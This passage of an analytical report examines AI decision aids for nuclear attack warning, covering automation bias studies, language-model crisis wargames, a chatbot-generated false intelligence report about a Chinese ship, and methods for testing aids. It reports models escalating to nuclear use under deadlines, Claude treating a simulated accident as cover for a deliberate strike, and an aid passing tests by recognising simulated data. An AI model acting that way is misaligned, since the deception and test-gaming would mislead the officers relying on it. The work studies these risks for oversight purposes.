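False alarms did not explain the decline either, since people responded less even where the alerts were more informative. The response was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert, which suggests fatigue. Reducing false alarms may therefore not be enough to keep people responding. An aid could also help by warning only the areas at risk and ending each alert promptly.

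Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the public's response to the alerts prevented 35 to 45 per cent of potential civilian casualties. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided a further 8 to 15 per cent of the casualties in the later months. Both figures come from a model of what would have happened if people had responded differently, so they are less certain than the decline in response.

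The response was nearly twice as large on days when the government also issued special nationwide warnings about Russian operations. People may have been more frightened on those days anyway. Special warnings would also probably lose their effect if the government issued them often.

Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) reports that after more than four years of war, some Ukrainians still rush to shelters while others ignore the sirens. According to *Perception of the threat of War in Israel*, some civilians in Israel were killed or injured in the Gaza conflicts of 2009, 2012 and 2014 because they had not followed emergency instructions. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review, describes a similar "evacuation fatigue" after repeated false alarms about wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides.

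### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A decision aid that gives a verdict or recommendation can mislead people in more ways than a siren can. Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, called undue distrust or algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias and algorithm aversion in a peer-reviewed survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Very few respondents knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Far more people use AI now, so the survey is a poor guide to how much today's public would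 trust AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a preprint, reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

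In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public did so 9 per cent of the time. These rates are based on all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

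The public may have had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds they identified only 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. A clear difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. It could come from the cadets' training, the kind of people who attend West Point or the three years between the surveys.

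The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, and concludes that undue distrust was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading. It is based on nearly as many rounds as the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who were already right and kept their answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

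None of these figures directly measures c. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch, so the error went uncorrected but did not count as automation bias. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when an aid wrongly gives no alert.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Telling trained users how well an aid has performed in tests can therefore affect how much they trust it, if the tests resemble the situation they are in.

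### A false warning of a North Korean launch

An experiment for an undergraduate thesis studied a situation closer to attack warning. Its 113 participants, about two-thirds of whom had no relevant expertise, judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early warning indicators. Participants had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

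Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI, although the researcher had written or altered it. In the final crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

| Group | Chose to strike | People (calculated from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
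| AI that had made one obvious error earlier | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The reliable record more than tripled the share of people who chose to strike, but the groups were small, so the true difference between the first two could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague.

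Real officers would take the decision far more seriously than people filling in a survey, and they would have more training. But they might have worked with the aid for years without seeing it fail, and they could not check thousands of sensor readings as easily as 25 indicators.

People can become worse at catching an aid's errors when it is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with such an aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that 10 alarms in 100 are false and reviewers catch half of those, so five get through. If a better aid reduces false alarms to four in 100 but reviewers now catch only a tenth of them, 3.6 get through. That is still an improvement, but reviewers stop only 0.4 false alarms per 100 alarms, down from five. By the earlier inequality, human review would then be worth its delay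 only if acting on a false alarm did more than 240 times as much harm as the delay does in a real attack, compared with 18 times before.

### Trust that depends on agreement

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a crisis simulation run by the European Leadership Network, a think tank. Participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They went through the same nuclear crisis three times, first with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, then with added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and finally with on-screen warnings about points where bias might affect them.

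Groups tended to accept AI output that fitted what they already believed. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the output contradicted their beliefs, they were more likely to set it aside than to examine its assumptions. Participants also worried that leaders might be tempted to take greater risks if the AI estimated a low chance of conflict.

The exercise was small, and the report on it gives neither the number of participants nor any measured effects. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the last round could have come from practice. The findings are best treated as ideas to test.

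If people trust AI selectively, that is most dangerous in a crisis, when officers already expect an attack. They would accept an AI warning more readily than an AI report that the warning was false. The Vincennes crew made a similar mistake when they read their instruments as showing the attack they expected.

### Judging the evidence before seeing the machine's verdict

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the aid's. Kahn and colleagues used this order, and few cadets then followed wrong advice. But nobody saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't show that the order was the reason.

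Having people judge before they see the aid's answer also makes their agreement with it stronger evidence. In the North Korea experiment, 8.8 per cent of people chose to strike without AI advice and 31.4 per cent did after a false warning from a reliable AI. If people would recognise 95 per cent of real attacks in both cases, an independent judgement that an attack was under way would multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.088, or about 11. The same judgement made after seeing the AI's warning would multiply them by 0.95 / 0.314, or about three. For the crisis alarm, the independent judgement would raise the chance of a real attack from 30 to 82 per cent, while the later one would raise it to only 56 per cent. The exact numbers mean little, because choosing to strike is a much bigger step than confirming a warning.

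The aid should still raise the alarm at once and show which sensors reported, holding back only its score and recommendation until the officer has made an independent judgement. In the 25-minute schedule for an ICBM attack, officers using an aid spend four and a half minutes waiting for the radar. A duty officer could use one of those minutes to make that judgement without delaying anyone. A second judgement after the radar report would leave the president one minute less. On a ship with 9 to 15 seconds to decide, there is no time for an independent judgement, since study participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a simple drawing of an aircraft.

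A drawback of this order is that people who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the aid is right. The officer should therefore record a probability and a reason rather than a firm verdict, and someone else should compare the officer's assessment with the aid's.

### Appointing a dissenter

A group can also appoint someone to argue against its current view. Participants in the European simulation said that objecting felt socially risky once a group had begun to agree, and that the people who spoke most confidently often determined the decision. They concluded that procedures should allow people to express doubt. However, the simulation did not compare groups with and without an appointed dissenter, so it offers no evidence that appointing one improves decisions.

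A dissenter who has the same information as everyone else may have little to add. On the Gettysburg, people outside the command team were the first to notice the mistake. A good dissenter would be an officer at another command post with direct access to the sensor data, whose job is to look for the evidence that would most clearly prove the group wrong. This officer should challenge decisions to dismiss an alarm as well as decisions to believe one. Commanders would also have to protect the dissenter's career, because two American warning crews lost their posts for taking eight minutes to make an assessment.

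The dissenter can prepare while waiting for the radar, so only speaking adds delay. Speaking for one minute would take up a third of the three minutes scheduled for senior officers to assess the threat. If nobody on a ship has a minute to spare, any crew member should be able to stop an engagement with one agreed phrase, and crews should practise responding to it.

### Practising with wrong advice

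Practice with wrong advice has the most direct experimental support of the three measures. In the North Korea experiment, one obvious AI error beforehand reduced the share of people who chose to strike from 31.4 to 9.1 per cent, almost the same share as without AI. Such practice requires training time but takes no time during an attack.

The final crisis in the experiment came within minutes of the AI's error, so the result does not show whether the effect would last for months. The experiment also did not include a real attack that the AI detected but the indicators did not show. People who had seen the AI fail might have ignored a correct warning too. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, frequent false alarms made students slower to respond to genuine failures.

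Training should therefore mix false warnings and false reassurance with cases in which the aid is right and the crew's first impression is wrong. If training used only false warnings, a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting all of the aid's advice. Instructors should score crews on how well they distinguish good advice from bad, and tell them the correct answers afterwards.

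## How language models behave as advisers in a crisis

In the experiments on aircraft and North Korea, the AI gave simple advice, such as that an aircraft was hostile or that there was a 67 per cent chance of a launch. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence reports, suggest what they mean and recommend a response. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says that such models already advise human strategists, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos.

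Governments' promises of human control over nuclear decisions do not cover advice from language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that have made such a promise in some form. The Inquirer lists fewer states.

### No fixed threshold

The aid in the numerical example has a fixed alarm threshold, so designers can calculate how often it will be wrong. A language model has no such threshold. It writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing words with some randomness. Its instructions, the documents it receives and the wording of the question can all affect whether it calls an event an attack.

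Jensen and colleagues measured how much language models' answers vary when the same question is repeated. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of each scenario five times, choosing from a fixed list of options shown in random order. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four agreed 67 per cent of the time. In the remaining third of cases, no option was chosen more than three times, so an officer who asked only once could easily have got a different recommendation by asking again.

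Developers can make a model's answers less random, but rewording a question may still change the answer. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In their own tests, they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. Because the sentences were added together, the tests can't show which one had the effect. A frightened official might well type something similar, or ask a question such as "Which cities will the missiles hit first?", which presents the missiles as fact.

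A language model also tends to express its confidence in words such as "likely". No ordinary word separates 99 per cent from the 99.9 per cent that retaliation requires in the example. The model will give a percentage if asked, but it generates that number the same way as the rest of its text. Developers would have to check the calibration of these percentages as they would for any other score. Several leading models guess on half or more of the questions they fail to answer correctly.

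Fluent writing can discourage people from checking what it says. Defense One (2026) reports research from the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong. The article also cites a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' agreeable manner gives people false confidence in what they already believe. In a crisis, a language model may therefore give officers who expect an attack a fluent answer that reinforces their expectation.

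### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot helped to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

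Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official said that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

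The CNN passage in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) relies on four unnamed sources. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third source said military aircraft were already in the air. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch commented. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot's mistake was subtle or absurd. One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but nobody knows how China would have responded.

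Several safeguards failed before the aircraft took off. The analyst missed the error, and the report apparently had no label showing that AI had identified the cargo, since officials learned this only by investigating. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, points out that the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. NORAD's line check caused the same kind of confusion in June 1980. Schuler also cites CNN's finding that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

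A check of the underlying intelligence caught the error before anyone took a step that would have been hard to undo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own text credits officials who "dug deeper" into the report. The difference matters because, in CNN's account, the people who caught the mistake were not the ones who had made it. It is unclear whether a rule required the check or somebody simply had doubts.

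The military could have followed a slow cargo ship for days while someone reread the evidence, but during a missile attack the same check would have to fit into minutes. An aid that uses a language model should therefore attach the source to each factual statement as it writes, and any program that later reformats the text should have to keep those sources and the AI label.

### Payne's crisis games

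The chatbot in the ship case got a fact wrong, but language models may also recommend what to do. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash act when they lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. The two invented countries loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks.

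On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intended action. They then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne scored them on a scale up to 1,000. Nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, started at 125, tactical (battlefield) nuclear strikes at 450, and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and it told only the model whose move it had changed.

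Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine were open-ended, although play stopped after 40 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest escalation in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% (1 of 6) | 100% (8 of 8) |
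| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

The one-in-six figure includes both sides of the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. In open-ended games, the model usually held back, even while it was losing territory. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply before time ran out. Two games ended in all-out war because the accident rule escalated the model's choices, which were a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

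An officer should not take a model's warning about its own bias as a sign that the model has corrected for that bias. In a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 wrote at turn 13 that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but at turn 19 it chose the campaign of tactical strikes. Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, and threatened a strategic attack on the same turn.

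In Payne's games, a side that was behind when time ran out had lost for good, so holding back while behind meant certain defeat. By contrast, a president who lets the deadline pass on a false warning loses nothing. The games therefore do not show that GPT-5.2 would recommend launching on doubtful evidence. They do give a reason to distrust restraint that developers have observed only in tests without a time limit, because a countdown in the model's instructions might change its advice.

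The deadline may not have caused the whole change, either. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while the games with a deadline were about resources, a military standoff, the survival of a regime and fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that this design cannot fully separate the effects of time and scenario. If the games were independent, a difference in nuclear use as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about three times in 1,000, and the difference in wins about six times in 100.

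No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9 per cent of the time. A model used as an adviser may therefore fail to recommend a peaceful option even when it is on the list.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

Payne's paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, which works out to 20 out of 21, and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in the same share. News reports often described this as the models using nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his own summary for general readers, Payne says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in "almost all games".

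All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's simulations, and only once because a model, Gemini, chose it. The other two were accidents, in which the software made a model's move more aggressive. The LessWrong critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's own totals include such moves. Common Dreams wrote that the models "decided" to deploy nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the scenarios, but there were only seven scenarios, and some of the escalation was accidental.

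Counting each side separately gives a lower rate of nuclear use than counting games. By Payne's percentages, Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 12 of its 14 appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. The total is 32 of 42 appearances, or 76 per cent, including accidents. This rate is still very high, but it measures how often a side used nuclear weapons at least once in a game, not how often a model would recommend them when asked.

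### How far the results apply

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models give one recommendation at a time, and they chose nuclear weapons far less often than in Payne's study. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, and no model chose actual use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average. A 1.9 per cent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 19 per cent of games of that length, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight.

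The number of turns therefore explains only part of the gap. In a game, each side reacts to the other's last provocation, and the instructions also affect how the models play. In its reasoning in one scenario, Claude cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again and that it must press its advantage. Seven of the eight models in the benchmark chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, so invented countries may give different results from real ones. Neither study can establish which answers were right.

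In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that Payne's abstract scenarios reveal little about real escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually stayed limited and tended to occur when a country was about to lose a regional war rather than when its survival was at stake. But Keay required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, so these results depend on the instructions too. Two critics in War on the Rocks argue that treating games between language models as wargaming is a category error, because wargaming is a method for studying how people think. Their objection does not affect the games' value as evidence about the models themselves.

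Older studies had similar results. In a wargame summarised by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. Payne suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's usual restraint and that a deadline can overcome that restraint. Outsiders cannot confirm this without details of OpenAI's training.

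OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's games, but nobody appears to have repeated the games with them. The models that escalated also reasoned fluently about the risks, so the results give no reason to assume that more capable models would be more careful, although they might be.

### Judging an ambiguous warning

All these studies test what models do in a conflict, and they provide much less evidence on whether a model can tell a real attack from a false alarm. The closest evidence is the predictions in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini took this as a sign of future restraint. In the regime survival game, Gemini predicted a purely conventional attack just before the tactical nuclear strikes. Officers could make the same mistake with an enemy whose earlier alerts had not led to attacks.

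Another of Payne's examples is less convincing. In a game about fear of a first strike, Gemini wrote that the "crying wolf" of its opponent, GPT-5.2, might hide a real attack, but predicted only a nuclear threat. Payne counts this as a failure because all-out war followed. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which is a threat, so Gemini's prediction of the choice was nearly right. A simulated accident turned the warning into war.

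About 86 per cent of games had at least one accident, and these accidents also tested how models handle false signals they have sent themselves. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident was useful cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent could not know that the first step had been a mistake. In a real crisis, the safer advice would usually be to tell the other side about the mistake at once.

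*Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game in which two models compete with incomplete information. Many of the models settled on the same plan of building up a uranium economy and a missile silo, finding the enemy and launching as soon as they were ready. Under the game's later rules, nuclear weapons were used in 78 per cent of matches. The game included an early warning signal, but it never went off, so the losing model had no warning to respond to. The paper leaves testing a working signal to a future experiment.

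None of these studies tests whether a model uses the base rate correctly. A model given the sensor's error rates and both base rates from the numerical example should put the chance that the alarm is real at 30 per cent in the crisis and one in 23,000 in normal times. It should give the same answers when the question is reworded, the order of the reports changes or a countdown appears. Until a model passes such a test, software that calculates the probability directly should supply it, and the language model should only explain it.

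### A model that argues for restraint

A language model could also be used to slow people down. Sankaran, whose algorithm would look for evidence that an alert is false, distinguishes two kinds of stress on decision-makers. The first comes from having too much information and too little time, and computers have helped with that since the 1950s. The second comes from the fear of causing mass deaths, and Sankaran hopes that an argument that the alarm is false would help with it. A language model could search launch notices, solar forecasts and maintenance logs for innocent explanations, and write up any it finds while the officers wait for the radar.

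One of Sankaran's examples shows why an adviser has to do more than check for sensor errors. When Soviet forces raised their readiness during the NATO exercise of 1983, Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, recommended that US forces not raise theirs. An official review later called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The Soviet alert was real, so a program that looked only for false signals would have found nothing wrong. A useful adviser would have had to suggest that the Soviet Union was afraid of the exercise.

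Keay sees more value in widening the range of options. Models could explore far more ways a crisis might develop than a human staff can, and show where escalation might stop. Most of this work would have to happen before a crisis, because a 500-word briefing takes about two minutes to read, nearly a quarter of the 8.5 minutes the president has to decide in the 25-minute schedule. During a warning, the model could check a short list of prepared options and point out reversible ones that nobody has mentioned, such as moving the president or calling the other government.

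Advice in favour of restraint is useful only if it depends on the evidence. A model told to argue for a false alarm will do so even when the attack is real. Suppose it produces a convincing innocent explanation for 80 per cent of false alarms and 20 per cent of real attacks. For the crisis alarm, the chance of attack starts at 30 per cent. It falls to about 10 per cent if the model finds a convincing explanation and rises to 63 per cent if it doesn't. If the model is equally convincing for false alarms and real attacks, the chance stays at 30 per cent whether or not it finds one.

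With harms weighted as before, and measured in units of the harm from a mistaken shot, firing the interceptor at every such alarm is worth about 0.5. Firing only when the first model finds no innocent explanation is worth 0.82. If the second model talks the crew out of firing 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the attack is real, the value falls to 0.1, so the crew would do better with no adviser than with one that is persuasive but has no real information.

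Developers would have to show that the model's arguments are stronger for false alarms than for real attacks, even under a deadline, and show what happens when the model's files are incomplete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such models cannot detect whether relevant context is missing. A result of "no launch notice found" means little if nobody has updated the file. The fairest test would compare the model with an officer who has the same documents and a checklist of innocent explanations, because if the officer does as well, the model adds only another source of error.

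## Testing an aid that almost never sees a real attack

Developers have to show that an aid works before crews rely on it, whether it scores sensor readings or writes advice. Accuracy, the share of cases the aid gets right, is the usual measure, but it is nearly useless for attack warning because attacks are so rare. In the numerical example, where one event in a million is an attack, an aid with an alarm threshold of 2 is right 97.7 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 4 increases accuracy to 99.997 per cent, although the aid then misses half of all attacks, and an aid that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time.

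The mix of cases in a test can also make an aid look better than it is. In Cazares's cargo example, one item in 100 contained explosives, so only 15 per cent of the scanner's alarms were real. If half the items had contained explosives, 95 per cent of its alarms would have been real. Cazares considers such balanced tests cost-effective, provided testers recalculate the share of real alarms for the base rate they expect in service.

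### The rule of three

Harmless events are plentiful, so testers can at least count false alarms. If each event has the same chance p of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of no false alarms in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on p, which for large n is close to

p = 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations. The rule shows how common a complication could be even though it has not happened yet.

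| False-alarm rate to support | Events without a false alarm | Years at 1,000 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| About 2 in a million (two independent sensors, both above 3) | about 1.6 million | about 1,600 |

Most aids good enough to pass such a test would still fail it. An aid with a true false-alarm rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of going 30 years without a false alarm. It would need a true rate of about one in 285,000 to have a 90 per cent chance. A single false alarm would lengthen the test from 30 years to 47.

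The events must also be independent. Replaying one recorded false alarm 1,000 times provides little more evidence than replaying it once. Cazares points out that when a system watches a continuous stream of data, nobody can say how many times it correctly did nothing. A developer who counted every 10-second scan of the sky as an event would collect about three million events a year, and could claim to have supported the two-sensor rate in little over six months. But two false alarms per million scans would mean about six false alarms a year. Counting by time avoids this problem, because T years without a false alarm support a rate below 3/T a year however the developer divides up the data.

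For misses, the rule gives no limit at all, since the number of real nuclear missile attacks is zero.

### Recorded alarms and real launches

A simple test is to replay recorded false alarms, where the data survive, and see whether the aid repeats the mistake. The replay should run at the original speed and keep the late, missing and contradictory messages, because cleaning up the data would make the aid's task easier than the one the officers faced. Even a faithful replay can't supply results for new requests the aid might make, such as asking a radar for another look.

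Developers who know the recordings can also tune the aid until it passes. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the Pentagon tests AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers never give to the developers. The set has to include unfamiliar conditions, allow for erroneous inputs and grow over time. In attack warning it would grow slowly, because serious false alarms are rare and each one stops being a fresh test once testers explain to the developers why the aid failed on it.

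Routine missile tests and space launches give the aid real rockets to detect. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches into three types. Sensors will probably detect the first two types, but only launches of the first type could become reportable events. The third type is research rockets, which sensors might detect but are not expected to. Testers can get the planned time, place and path of each launch and compare the aid's report with what flew. Research rockets would show whether the aid mistakes them for missiles, the error that alarmed Russia in 1995.

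Missile launches are common enough to provide useful statistics on how often an aid misses one. If the Colorado control station detects six missiles in a quiet shift, 50 such shifts would provide 300, and an aid that detected them all would be shown to have a miss rate that is probably below 1 per cent. That estimate applies to peacetime launches, which mostly involve one or a few missiles from known sites. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the 2025 fiscal year assessment by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), reports that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be realistic.

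Wars test these systems more harshly. The agency analysed how its systems performed in real events and used the results to improve software and identify additions to its test programme. But the test office has no access to the Army's data on Patriot, which has defended Ukraine against Russian attacks.

Developers can also run the aid silently beside the existing system, feeding it live data without anyone acting on its output. Testers then investigate every disagreement, since either system may be wrong. This comparison can't detect mistakes that both systems make. A silent run gives good estimates of common things, such as delays, abstentions and the number of minor alerts a crew would receive, but it will probably miss rare faults. In the numerical example, a year-long run has about a 1 in 10 chance of encountering the shared fault that occurs once in 10,000 events. The highest harmless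 reading in a typical year would be only slightly above 3, so the run would provide little direct evidence about a threshold of 4.

### How simulated attacks can mislead

Only simulation can show how an aid handles a large nuclear attack. Simulation is also used for more ordinary tests, as in April and May 2025, when the Space Force used it to test new software for classifying objects on the early warning radar at Clear, Alaska.

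The simulations also have weaknesses. DOT&E has reported since 2021 that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them. Independent testers have not yet accredited all of the agency's models, meaning they have not approved each one for a particular use. In the 2024 fiscal year the agency also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole missile defence system. DOT&E thinks nobody can fully assess how well the system works without it.

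Running an inaccurate simulation more times does not make it accurate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) distinguishes random error, which more samples reduce, from systematic error, which they do not. Suppose that simulated attacks give readings averaging 4, as in the numerical example, but a real enemy's missiles would average 3. At a threshold of 3, the aid misses 16 per cent of simulated attacks. A million runs would reduce the margin of error on that figure to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the aid would still miss half of the real missiles.

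The manual forbids validating a simulation with the data developers used to build it. If there are no live data for the whole simulation, testers can validate parts of it separately, compare it with other models or vary its assumptions to see which ones matter. For example, they could check a simulated exhaust plume against a real launch, but they couldn't check an assumption about how many missiles an enemy would fire first this way. According to the manual, a lack of live data may rule out accreditation.

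A machine-learning aid can also pass a test by recognising simulated data. If every attack in its training data is simulated and every harmless event comes from real recordings, it may learn to tell simulated noise from recorded noise and score almost perfectly. Testers can catch this by adding simulated harmless events to the test. If the aid raises alarms for those too, it has probably learned to recognise simulations rather than attacks.

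Deliberate deception needs a separate test, because the rule of three assumes that future events will resemble past ones. An adversary who found one input that fooled the aid could use it every time. A team independent of the developers should try to provoke false alarms and to hide simulated attacks. It should report what worked and how much access and effort it took, because a probability would mean little here. DOT&E reports that nobody has yet rigorously tested the missile defence system as a whole against cyberattack under realistic conditions.

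### Failed sensors and wrong advice

Testers should also introduce faults deliberately. They should use a copy of the system with no connection to live displays, because NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began with test data. They can disconnect a sensor, freeze its last reading, delay its messages or corrupt the missile count on its way to the command centre. In each case the aid should report a fault instead of "no attack".

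The 2011 instruction rates each element of the theatre warning system by the worst of its sensor, processor and communications. Testers can make each of these fail in turn and check that the rating changes. Faults can also coincide, as they did on the Gettysburg. Ten components can produce 10 single failures, 45 pairs and 120 combinations of three, which is few enough to test them all.

Some exercises should shut off the aid completely partway through. Under the instruction, sensor sites pass their data by voice if the data lines or computers fail, but people who have used an aid for years may be out of practice at working without it.

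Exercises in which crews receive wrong advice measure c, the share of false alarms that a reviewer catches. A precise estimate takes many trials. If crews catch 10 false alarms out of 20, the true value of c could plausibly be anywhere between 27 and 73 per cent. When one alarm in 10 is false, human review is worth its delay only if a mistaken action does more than 12 times as much harm as the delay if c is 73 per cent, or more than 33 times as much if c is 27 per cent. If crews catch 50 out of 100, this threshold is between 15 and 23 times. The trials should involve many crews and, like training, mix wrong advice with right. Crews in an exercise also know that they are not under attack, so c could be different in a real crisis.

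Parts that pass separate tests still need testing together. Cazares describes adding a second scanner that examines only the cargo that the first one flags. The first catches 90 of the 100 explosives and the second catches 88 of those 90, so the pair misses 12. The pair's detection rate is therefore 88 per cent, lower than either scanner's own rate of 90 or 98 per cent. However, adding the second scanner raises the share of final alarms that are real from 15 to 81 per cent.

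### Measures to report

| Measure | How to report it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | For each level of alarm, with the upper limit beside the count | One year without any supports only a rate below three a year |
| Misses by type of attack | For each missile type and size of attack, with the number of tests | An average can hide a type that the aid never detects |
| Share of alarms that are real | At several base rates | The test may contain far more attacks than real life |
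| Calibration | The share of attacks at each level of score, with real and simulated events kept apart | Nearly all the evidence for high scores comes from simulations |
| Rate of abstention | Separately for inconclusive evidence and for faults, with the share of attacks in each | An aid can avoid errors by rarely giving a verdict |
| Time to a corrected verdict | From the first wrong message until every recipient has the correction | An average may omit errors that nobody corrected |

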